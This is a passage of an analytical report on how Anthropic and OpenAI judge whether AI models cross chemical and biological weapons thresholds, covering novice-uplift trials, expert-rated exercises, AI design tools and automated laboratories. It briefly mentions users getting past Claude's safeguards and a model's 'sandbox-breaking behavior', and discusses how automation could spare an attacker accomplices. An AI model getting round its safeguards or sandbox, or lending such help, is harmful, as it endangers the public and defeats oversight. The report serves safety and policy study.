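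A low score on a written test can therefore be more informative than a high one. A model that cannot diagnose a failed experiment from an expert's description is unlikely to help a novice who describes it badly. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a novice can extract and use it. Models have scored above nearly all specialists since 2025, so the test can no longer rule out that they would help a novice, and further increases in score are weak evidence of how much more a novice would achieve.

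A laboratory trial can put an upper bound on the size of the effect, at least for the models and people it includes. Hong and colleagues say their pooled estimate makes an average improvement of more than about 2.6-fold on a typical task unlikely. This is useful because some written tests might have led people to expect a much larger effect. The estimate does not rule out smaller improvements that might count as "meaningful" under the High threshold.

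The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a supply of materials and models without their usual filters, all of which an attacker would have to obtain. They also did not have to complete the tasks as a single project or turn the product into a weapon. But they worked four hours a day, could not study at home and had only eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could enable.

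The age of the models tested is a larger problem. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for synthesising viruses and bacteria, according to Hindustan Times. This suggests that novices can now get better information, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, comes closest. It describes a small trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3, another recent AI model, on planning but not laboratory work. The difference was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that Beam gives novices no material uplift. At most, this suggests that releasing Beam adds little to what people can already do with Kimi K3, and a small trial can easily miss a real difference. The trial did not measure how much either model helps compared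 with the internet or the tools of 2021.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI came to treat models as past this line

Anthropic was the first of the two to act, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the stricter ASL-3 protections that its policy then required for CBRN-3, the predecessor of CB-1. Anthropic called the decision precautionary. Its models had improved on its tests to the point where it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 could help people with basic science backgrounds develop such weapons.

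Besides the planning trial, Anthropic cited experts' attempts to obtain dangerous help, long virology tasks and tests of biological knowledge. The experts noted "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway", according to The Stack. They also found that both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 made critical errors that would have prevented many people from succeeding. In the planning trial, results were 2.53 times the control group's with Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Sonnet 4. Both models therefore helped, but Anthropic released only Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safeguards.

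Three weeks later, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether such tests show that a model could help an amateur make a weapon. Hong and colleagues cite them on the main weakness, that tests of knowledge leave out practical execution and hands-on skill. Anthropic's planning trial at least involved human beginners. The Future of Life Institute looked for similar trials in July 2025 and listed none for the other six developers it reviewed, including OpenAI.

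In June, OpenAI still placed o3 below High, as BGR reported. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent as High, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company couldn't be sure the model could give such help, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). When OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in August, it described the evidence in almost identical words.

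The blog AI Lab Watch, in its review of OpenAI's evidence, noted that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as earlier models such as o3, so test scores alone don't easily explain the change from June to July. ChatGPT agent could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, which might make the same knowledge more useful to a novice. OpenAI may also have become less willing to release a model while in doubt. Either would be a reasonable ground for caution, though not a measurement of uplift.

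The laboratory trial later tested some of the same models. Participants could use Opus 4 from the beginning and GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks. The main result is only weak evidence that both companies had been too cautious, because they had claimed only that they could not rule out meaningful help, and the trial did not rule it out either. The result would have been stronger evidence against a claim that these models could reliably guide a novice through the whole process.

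In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities, meaning that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background "synthesize a known weapon". In 2025, the company had said only that it could not rule this ability out. It had also treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July 2026, according to its report on that model. Anthropic described the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 as providing limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

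The short description of CB-1 in the Mythos 5.1 report is easier to meet than the definition in Anthropic's policy because it leaves out deployment and the minimum level of damage. Written tests, expert judgement and planning trials can support the conclusion that a model gives useful advice on synthesis. To show that novices can act on that advice, Anthropic or an independent group would have to repeat the laboratory trial with current models, and with enough participants or easy enough tasks that the result does not depend on nine successes.

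## Helping experts make novel weapons

An expert can already read the literature, choose a method and notice when an experiment is going wrong, so a model that mainly teaches adds little. To help an expert make something new, a model has to supply judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, the ability to design a molecule or organism with chosen properties, or knowledge of a field outside the expert's training.

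In practice, AI may help experts most by supplying expertise in fields outside their own. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers the whole path from designing an agent to testing and spreading it, and hardly anyone is a leading specialist in all of it. A team would normally recruit the people it lacked, but this takes time, and anyone it approached could refuse or report the project. A model that replaced one of those people would remove both the delay and that risk.

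Experts can also benefit more from a flawed model because they quickly reject many of its wrong answers. But this advantage disappears in the situation CB-2 describes, where a team uses a model because it has no specialist and so lacks the person best able to check the model's answers.

### Novelty and danger

A new agent is not necessarily more dangerous than an old one. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, whereas the AI-designed viruses described below infect only bacteria. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses about helping experts cover only weapons that are both new and highly dangerous. Help with smallpox would therefore count towards the lower thresholds, even though a smallpox attack could kill more people than many new agents would.

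The thresholds should treat novel weapons separately only if novelty makes an attack harder to stop. The main argument that it does is that governments would be less prepared. The US government says it holds enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country, but it would have no vaccine stockpiled for a new virus. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first vaccines to pass large trials reached the public in December. No earlier vaccine had been developed nearly as quickly, but more than a million people had died by then.

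Controls on chemicals also depend on precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, old or new, but its routine inspections focus on lists of known substances. Soviet scientists developed the Novichok nerve agents decades ago, but the convention's members added them to the lists only in 2019, a year after somebody used one in an attempted assassination in England.

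On the other hand, few people with the necessary training want to kill large numbers of strangers, and those who do may not need a novel weapon. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, an expert with intent and opportunity chose a well-known agent.

More recent evidence suggests that intent among trained people is not extremely rare. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could support biological weapons development. According to Mondo's *Razvijali biološko oružje pomoću AI?*, Anthropic counted about 35 attempts between November 2025 and September 2026 by users it suspected of state-backed weapons development.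 It also found at least five cases in which users got past Claude's safeguards. The suspicions are unproven. People who work on vaccines and antidotes ask similar questions, and Anthropic became suspicious partly because the users had hidden their identities and locations. If the suspicions are correct, the attempts involved states, which Righetti left out of his estimate of the risk from lone attackers.

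An attacker might also gain little from inventing an agent, because very dangerous ones already exist in nature or were developed by past weapons programmes. Righetti's estimate that an epidemic started with a known virus would kill 2.5 million people on average supports this argument. The danger of known agents is a good reason to take the lower threshold seriously, but a weaker reason to ignore new ones. Governments restrict access to the worst known agents and prepare for them specifically, so a new agent could still be useful to an attacker.

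Testing is the hardest problem for anyone who wants a new weapon. Montague argues that nobody can tell from a design whether a new agent would spread in the real world. Anthropic's definition covers this by including verification and validation among the tasks a team must be able to complete with the model. Montague's argument applies to contagious agents but has little bearing on chemicals, which do not have to spread from person to person. An attacker may also accept a much higher chance of failure than an army would. Most untested agents would presumably fail, but a threshold that covers millions of deaths has to allow for the ones that would work.

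### What AI design tools have produced

In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, reported that a model built to find medicines could also propose toxic molecules. It produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including both known chemical weapons and new molecules.

The researchers did not make any of the molecules. Predicting that a molecule is toxic does not establish that it is, or that anyone could produce and use it. The length of the list is also a poor measure of the added danger, since chemists already know many extremely toxic substances and an attacker needs only one. The experiment did show that a tool built for medicine can also give its users the ability to cause harm.

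In 2025, a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI models trained on genetic sequences to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The team built and tested roughly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked.

Bacteriophages are among the simplest and best-studied viruses, and the models' developers had excluded viruses that infect people from the training data. About 19 in 20 designs failed, and the team could identify the ones that worked because testing a bacteriophage is quick and safe. The experiment weakens the claim that AI can only copy existing organisms, but it does not refute Montague's objection, because nobody has a comparable test for whether a new virus would spread through a human population.

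Specialists chose the problem, ran the software and judged the output in both cases. The upper thresholds are meant for this kind of help, but they mostly don't apply to the tools that provided it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks cover only their own models, so they don't bind a university or small company that releases a model trained on genomes. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 apply to large general-purpose models. The developer of a specialised design tool may therefore not be subject to any threshold, even if the tool could contribute more directly to a novel weapon than any chatbot.

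General models are also learning to operate such tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains in coding and science* describes a test in which Mythos 5 had protein-design software but no human help. According to Anthropic, the model matched or beat experienced operators and found strong drug candidates for nine of 14 targets. The design ability came partly from the software, and the model replaced the person who knew how to choose and run it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 on a later protein-design test, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1.

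A general model could cross CB-2 even if other software did the design work, because Anthropic's definition covers what a team can accomplish "using the model" and does not exclude other tools. A developer that tested its model without those tools could underestimate what a team can do with both.

### Anthropic's verdicts on CB-2

Anthropic has placed all its leading models of 2026 below CB-2, with varying confidence.

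| Claude model | Month in 2026 | Verdict on CB-2 | Reason or qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Not crossed | Limited open-ended reasoning and strategic judgement |
| Mythos 5 | June | Not crossed | A much less clear judgement than for earlier models |
| Opus 5 | July | Not crossed | Less capable overall than the best Claude models |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Not crossed | Four disqualifying weaknesses, and some uncertainty |
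| Opus 5.5 | September | Not crossed | Only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Not crossed | Modest gains, but poor judgement of what is new |

Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview under the February wording of the threshold and the later models under the May wording, so the April verdict was on a slightly different question. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that experts gave the model's help a median score of 2 out of 4. *CB Threat Models*, a related summary, says the model could save even experts substantial time.

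In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because the current definition of CB-2 requires more than significant help. Significant help might have been enough under either of the earlier definitions, so the May revision matters more for Mythos 5 than it did for Opus 4.8.

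Anthropic also promoted Mythos 5 as the first model to consistently produce novel and convincing scientific hypotheses, according to The Decoder. In blinded comparisons, its scientists preferred the model's molecular biology hypotheses to those of earlier Claude models about 80% of the time. Yet the company later listed weak open-ended ideation among its reasons for placing Mythos 5 below CB-2. Both claims can be true, because the scientists compared Mythos 5 with earlier models, while the standard for CB-2 is the best people in the field. Still, someone who read only the announcement would expect the model to be better at science than the risk assessment indicates.

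### How Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1

The system card for Mythos 5.1 gives the most detailed public account of a CB-2 assessment. Anthropic had specialists in biological and chemical defence develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. Most of this work used an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards.

| Rating | What the help was worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search |
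| 1 | Comparable to a junior specialist |
| 2 | Saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields |
| 3 | Comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist |
| 4 | Rare and crucial insights, comparable to those of a world-leading expert |

The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. No expert in Anthropic's tests has yet given any model a 4, the rating closest to what CB-2 requires. The experts considered most of the scenarios feasible, but they had guided the model and could correct it.

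A group of Anthropic's science fellows tried a similar exercise to design a new or enhanced agent. The model contributed a lot to the design and helped them separate good options from bad ones. But reviewers found the plans only marginally feasible because of serious gaps in laboratory procedure and practical organisation. The fellows also needed their own scientific knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers.

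The closest test of whether AI could replace a specialist was a defensive exercise. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, paired each of five biologists with a skilled AI user and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two pairs included a plant disease specialist, and the other three included a general microbiologist.

The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure and scored highest for innovation. Frontier Design and Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. The specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical details the model had missed.

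This result points towards CB-2 more than the expert ratings do. The generalists nearly matched specialists who also had the model, which is a higher standard than a specialist working alone. But there were only five teams, and a biologist with a PhD in the right field is not necessarily one of the world's leading specialists. The teams also didn't have to carry out their plans. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but no team attempted it without the model.

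Two automated tests used unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. In one, Mythos 5.1 received measurements of RNA sequences but was not told what property had been measured. It had to predict the values for other sequences and design new ones with high values. Dyno had given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. The model's average score was above the 75th percentile of these people in design and above the 90th in prediction, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best human.

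In the other test, the model had to predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus shell, used to deliver gene therapies, would assemble correctly. It did this by reasoning alone and outperformed a basic application of a specialised protein model. Anthropic considers success on both tests necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences. The tests cover a well-defined step with a numerical score, while a weapons programme would also have to decide which problem to work on and recognise when an approach had failed.

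Anthropic based its verdict on weaknesses in that broader kind of work:

- The model rarely had ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to return to the same design however they prompted it.
- It accepted the user's framing of a problem, offered optimistic plans and withdrew its reassurances only when challenged.
- It almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misreported what real papers had concluded.
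- It gave guesses as if they were firm figures and ignored limits on space or staff when planning.

Anthropic had already counted the first two against Mythos 5 and added the others for Mythos 5.1. Users who knew the subject tended to catch the errors, while others carried them forward. This is a good reason to doubt that the model can replace a specialist a team lacks, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can speed up a team that already has one.

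Anthropic suspects that some of these faults were worse in the version it gave the experts than in the final model, and says this modestly lowers its confidence. It also reports that better prompting and better software around the model reduce the problems somewhat, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remain.

### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Later in September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses. The results for Mythos 5.2 in November were stronger. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes the system card's account of an exercise with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages and one about rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

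Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results without Mythos 5.2. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. If 16 hours is two working days, Mythos 5.2 made the work about seven times as fast. This is a large speedup, but acceleration alone does not count toward CB-2.

A team of bacteriophage experts submitted the report with the highest overall score, so specialist knowledge still seemed to help. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work. A team that relied on the model to choose a research direction could waste much of the time it saved elsewhere.

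### OpenAI's models and Critical in biology

OpenAI has announced only one Critical rating, for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of the model confirms. OpenAI assesses each category separately, so this rating implies nothing about biology.

OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6, a later model built for biology, only High in that field, so it probably did not consider Astra Critical in biology either. This inference is uncertain because a general model can outperform a specialised one, and a High rating does not show how close a model is to Critical.

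OpenAI's definition might also classify the same model differently from Anthropic's. To be Critical, a model must enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, but it does not have to be able to replace a world-leading specialist. A model that supplied the one idea an expert lacked could therefore be Critical even if it would be a poor substitute for that expert's colleagues. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 can significantly help well-resourced actors would not show that it is Critical, because significant help may not be enough to complete a weapon.

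### Does relying on expert judgement favour "not crossed"?

An independent review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. But it criticised Anthropic for relying on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three chemists gave ratings, for example, so replacing one of them could have changed the overall impression completely.

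The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test understated the model's ability. People could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of computing and a limit of one million tokens, the units of text that it processes. By comparing salaries with computing costs, the reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times as many resources. That comparison is crude, but Anthropic's own results support the concern. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when it had a 24-hour limit, twice as many tokens and the chance to study eight earlier attempts. The earlier attempts may explain much of that gain, so it is unclear how much the extra computing would have helped by itself.

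Another criticism was that Anthropic had not published any independent assessment of its chemical and biological verdict. Frontier Design had run the crop exercise and Dyno had scored the RNA test, but neither reported its own conclusion about CB-2. The UK's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the underlying model before Mythos 5.2 was released, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Outside testing does not necessarily cover the company's reasoning about each threshold.

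A broader criticism is that the way companies gather evidence makes them too likely to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold. gentic.news calls this a structural downward bias. Its article opens with the same sentences as *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about the Mythos 5 verdict, so the argument probably began with that essay.

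There is good reason to expect such a bias, because evidence that a model has crossed CB-2 is much harder to collect than evidence that it hasn't. No responsible developer will have a team build a new weapon to test a model, so the evidence that it has crossed the threshold will always be incomplete, while an expert who looks for serious mistakes will usually find some. Human specialists make mistakes too, so unless reviewers also rate real specialists' advice on the same scale, they may hold the model to a standard that the people it is supposed to replace would not meet. The crop exercise, which did include a human comparison, produced the result closest to CB-2.

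Expert ratings may also be too coarse to detect progress. Biologists' median rating was 2 for both Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5.1 in September, and biologists who had tried both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 did not rate the newer one higher. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, assumes that the newer model is still more capable for the purposes of a risk policy. If so, the ratings failed to detect the improvement. But the ratings may be accurate, and the models may have gained speed and knowledge without gaining much judgement.

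Experts can also overestimate how much AI helps. A fluent answer in a neighbouring field may impress an expert who cannot check it, and participants who say a task would have been impossible without AI may underestimate what they could have done alone. A verdict that relies on experts could therefore be wrong in either direction. The burden of proof affects the verdict more predictably. In 2025, Anthropic treated Opus 4 as having crossed the lower threshold because it could not rule that out. For CB-2, Anthropic has acknowledged uncertainty but still treated its models as below the threshold.

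Applying the 2025 rule to CB-2 would remove this asymmetry, but might put nearly every leading model above the threshold, whether or not it could replace a specialist. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how much a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Anthropic already acts as if there were one such level. It gave Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stricter biological safeguards than Opus 5, even though it placed all four between CB-1 and CB-2. It has not published a definition of the ability that separates the two groups.

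Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed CB-2, but asked what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. He was not convinced that the current method would identify, before release, the first model to cross the threshold. Anthropic could answer part of his question by stating before each exercise how close generalists using the model would have to come to leading specialists, and on how many tasks, for Anthropic to conclude that the model had crossed it.

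## Completing the whole engineering and synthesis cycle without a person

A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology without helping an expert. It does so if, once someone has connected it to laboratory tools, it can work "without human intervention" through the "full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" for a biological threat that is either "regulated or novel". This wording dates from 2023, and OpenAI has never explained how to apply it.

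### What the clause leaves open

The phrase "without human intervention" presumably still allows a person to give the initial instruction, because in any case of misuse a person chooses the goal. One part of OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity supports this reading, since it describes a model that attacks well-defended targets given only a high-level goal.

It is harder to say what a person may do after that. OpenAI describes a separate research category, Long-range Autonomy, as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions "without being directed by a human". An attacker who refilled a machine on the model's instructions would not be directing the model, but would be intervening in the ordinary sense of the word. If OpenAI deliberately chose "directed" for this category and "intervention" for the biological clause, the biological clause is stricter.

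A literal reading of the clause would exclude nearly every existing laboratory, because people stock the machines and clean up after them. A reading based on the danger would instead depend on whether the remaining human work takes skill. Almost anyone can put a labelled container in a place shown on a screen, but preparing its contents or noticing that a sample looks wrong may take years of practice. On this reading, a model could meet the clause even if its user loaded the machines, but not if it needed a trained technician at any point.

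If a laboratory requires a manager to sign off every order, a model that could finish the work if the manager always signed should still count as having the capability. The signature adds nothing to what the model can do, and OpenAI judges capabilities separately from safeguards.

OpenAI also doesn't say whether the equipment has to exist. If it doesn't, a model could be Critical because it gives perfect instructions to a hypothetical robot. Counting only existing equipment fits the wording better, since a model cannot complete anything with a machine that doesn't exist. But then a model that was below the threshold at its release could cross it years later, when a company starts selling a better machine. OpenAI accepts a similar point about software in its Frontier Governance Framework, where it treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, partly because better supporting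 software may later bring out more.

"Cycle" is ambiguous too. Biological engineers often describe their work as a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it means this cycle. The "and/or" also lets a model qualify through synthesis alone. A model might finish a procedure and produce something useless, so the clause presumably requires a product that works, though not necessarily that the model has checked it.

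The product does not have to be new, so reliability over a long procedure matters more than scientific originality. A known agent has to be "regulated", but OpenAI does not say which list decides this. One candidate is the set of common lists maintained by the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate their export controls (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025, *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*). These lists include diseases of animals and plants. On a literal reading, a model that could produce a regulated crop disease unaided would be Critical, even though OpenAI associates that level with millions of human deaths.

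### Why removing people could increase the danger

OpenAI's 2023 rationale for the clause mentions only the scale of attacks, but automation could also help an attacker by doing the practical work that takes experts years to learn and by removing the need for accomplices. If each person an attacker approached had a 10% chance of reporting the plan (an invented number), an attacker who had to recruit five people would have a 41% chance of being reported. Automation would remove this risk if it left the attacker with no need to recruit anyone.

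Automation also lets one person make many attempts, but it mostly saves labour, and each attempt still needs its own materials. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that materials account for most of the cost of experiments in an automated laboratory.

An attacker who rents the equipment may need suppliers instead of accomplices. The company that runs a remote laboratory receives the order, keeps records and can ask what the work is for. Automation leaves the fewest witnesses when the attacker owns the machines, but buying, installing and maintaining them takes money and some skill.

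### How an automated laboratory works

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a cloud laboratory as an automated laboratory that people run remotely through software. A customer specifies an experiment as code. Scheduling software turns the code into instructions for each machine and divides machine time among jobs. Robots then dispense liquids, move samples between instruments and take measurements, and the software returns the data.

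An AI model can take the place of a laboratory's customer by proposing a batch of experiments, reading the results and using them to design the next batch. The laboratory still has staff. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) describes robots and technicians doing the experiments at such facilities together.

### From Coscientist to the newest systems

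Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University presented an early example, Coscientist, in 2023. They built it around GPT-4, which searched for information, planned experiments and wrote code for laboratory equipment. Coscientist carried out two well-known types of reaction that join carbon atoms. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe this work as "end to end", but people moved the plates of samples between machines by hand. Since the model made the decisions, whether the work was free of human intervention depends on whether moving the plates counts as intervention.

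Some later systems did more of the scientific reasoning, but people still chose the problems and ran all the physical experiments. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues discuss three that proposed antibody-like proteins against the virus that causes COVID-19, new uses for existing drugs and a treatment for an eye disease. Laboratory tests supported these ideas. As of July 2026, the researchers knew of no verified case in which an AI system had made and experimentally confirmed a new discovery from end to end. A model might still meet OpenAI's clause, because an AI system might be able to automate the production of something known long before it can make a discovery.

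The largest demonstration with a detailed public account is OpenAI's project with Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, which OpenAI announced in February 2026. Over six rounds and six months, GPT-5 designed 480 plates containing 29,527 different mixtures to reduce the cost of making a harmless fluorescent protein using the machinery of cells but no living cells. Smith and colleagues report that the whole project used more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and its yield was 27% higher.

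The paper's description of its methods shows that people did more than prepare, load and unload materials, although the paper says human intervention was "largely limited" to those tasks.

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the goal and the test protein | People |
| Designing the mixtures | GPT-5 |
| Checking that a design could work on the equipment | Software, using rules that people had set |
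| Writing the robots' protocols | Ginkgo staff |
| Making the cell extract and DNA | People, partly at an outside company |
| Obtaining, preparing and loading the ingredients | People |
| Mixing, incubating and measuring on the plates | Robots |
| Interpreting results and planning the next round | GPT-5 |
| Improving the extract and DNA during the project | People |
| Retesting promising mixtures in small tubes | People |

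Some of the human steps contributed directly to the result. Performance improved sharply in the fourth round, after the team had improved the DNA and cell extract. In that round, the team also gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer and the paper that described the previous record. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the model. The $422 figure comes from the small tubes, which people handled by hand.

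Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws, but that rate overstates GPT-5's own reliability because software checked the designs first. The team had asked for twice as many designs as it needed because some failed this automatic check. Without the software, GPT-5 would presumably have wasted more experiments.

The project falls well short of OpenAI's clause even on the more lenient reading, because people wrote the protocols and prepared the cell extract, and both take skill. GPT-5 might have been able to write the protocols, but the team decided not to let it try. The task was also narrow, since every round repeated the same kind of experiment with different ingredients. A full cycle would consist of many different steps, each depending on the one before. OpenAI cautions that it has shown the improvement for only one protein and one production system. When the researchers tried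 one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, they could detect nine of them.

Checking the product may be harder to automate than making it. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues give the example of an autonomous materials laboratory that reported dozens of new compounds. Later analysis found that many were versions of known materials and that the laboratory's automated analysis fell below the standard a human expert would accept. The published correction withdrew the central claims that the compounds were new. These errors could occur even if the robots worked correctly. A model that completed a synthesis without human help could likewise make the wrong product and report success.

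*BioFirewall* (2026), an August paper on screening AI-generated biological designs, says that platforms are beginning to connect design software directly to laboratories, but that most of these connections have so far involved only simulated or dry runs.

### Is physical work still the bottleneck?

*No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that remote laboratories are currently too few and too hard to use to be a major danger. Its author counts only a handful of commercial providers. A 2025 RAND report found 15 organisations with cloud laboratories, but the essay says that most serve only the company that owns them. Contracts at one commercial provider reportedly start at more than $250,000 a year. Each provider has its own software, and new customers need help from its staff to get an experiment running. The author expects that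 a provider would question anyone who tried to make a pathogen this way.

Physical equipment also limits what a model can do. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues say that laboratory hardware has advanced more slowly than the software that controls it. Robots are good at repeating a procedure with small variations but much worse at rearranging themselves for a new kind of experiment. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) said more generally that "Biology is physical" and that useful progress depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing.

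Smith and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, are more optimistic and expect autonomous laboratories to replace more and more traditional laboratory work within a few years. According to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, investors have given Lila Sciences roughly half a billion dollars to build robotic laboratories and Periodic Labs $300 million for automated materials research. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Cloud LAB Act* (2026) describes a bill in the US Congress that would create a national network of cloud laboratories to give researchers better access to equipment.

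Brockmann and colleagues explain that a weapons programme might find commercial services attractive because it lacks equipment or wants to hide its work. They expect such services to help with only certain steps in most cases, which is consistent with the evidence so far. The sceptics are therefore probably right about the present, but part of their case is that there are few providers and that it is hard to become a customer. Both could change quickly with enough investment. The difficulty of automating many kinds of physical work is a more durable obstacle.

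Whether a model meets OpenAI's clause is a separate issue from how easily an attacker could get access to the equipment. If only one laboratory in the world had the equipment a model needed to complete the cycle, the model would arguably be Critical even if no attacker could get into the building, because the scarcity of equipment would reduce the risk without changing the model's capability.

The forum essay treats contract research organisations, where staff carry out experiments for customers, as a greater concern than cloud laboratories. If a model arranged experiments for an unskilled customer, technicians who did not know the work's purpose would provide the missing skill. The model would not meet a literal reading of the clause, because people had done the work, but much of the danger would be the same.

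### Screening customers and orders

Laboratories and their suppliers can refuse dangerous work, whatever the model can do. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues say that screening between digital design and physical work remains largely voluntary. They report proposals for cloud laboratories to verify their customers' identities, known as know-your-customer checks, and to set up a security consortium like the one through which gene-synthesis companies regulate themselves. The forum essay recommends that laboratories also examine the materials and procedures in each request.

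These checks would have to cover more than one order at a time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends that suppliers of synthetic genetic material verify customers and screen both the sequences and related orders. It also recommends controls on synthesis machines that customers own, since work done on them does not pass through a supplier. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also proposes limits on what an AI system can buy or make by itself, independent physical safety locks, and mandatory human authorisation for high-risk experiments.

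Some researchers would rely more on checking people than on checking designs. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that nobody can yet predict biological function reliably enough to recognise every dangerous design. It proposes three tiers of checks for users of biological AI tools. In the first, research institutions vouch for users. Vouching could also help laboratories decide whom to serve, but an institution can vouch for the wrong person. It would probably not have stopped the army scientist whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters. Brockmann and colleagues warn that limited screening may not deter a determined customer who can hide their identity and intentions.

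American proposals have focused on suppliers of genetic material. According to Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the US government's plan would require institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends extending these checks to orders from private companies and making suppliers report customers who fail them. Neither measure would by itself require laboratories to check the experiments they run for others.

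### Testing a model against the clause

No developer appears to have published a test of whether a model meets the full-cycle clause. OpenAI said the Ginkgo results might have implications for biosecurity, which it assesses through its Preparedness Framework, but it did not say how close GPT-5 came to meeting this part of the Critical threshold.

As with the novice threshold, written tests can at best rule the capability out. A more direct test would be to have a model make a harmless product in a well-equipped laboratory, and to record every human action and the reason for it. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend keeping records of an AI system's plans, tool use and human approvals so that others can check scientific results. Similar records would show whether people had loaded a machine, authorised a step or corrected the model's mistakes.

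A model could fail such a test because of the equipment rather than its own limits. To find out which, a developer could repeat the test with an assistant who does only what the model instructs and offers no advice. If the model succeeds only with the assistant, it can supply the judgement but still needs a person to do the physical work. OpenAI would have to decide before the test whether that work counts as human intervention.

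## How a crossing is declared and what it obliges a developer to do

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, no test score is sufficient by itself to classify a model as High or Critical, so people inside the company weigh test results with other evidence to decide whether it has crossed a threshold. They then decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

### From test results to a decision

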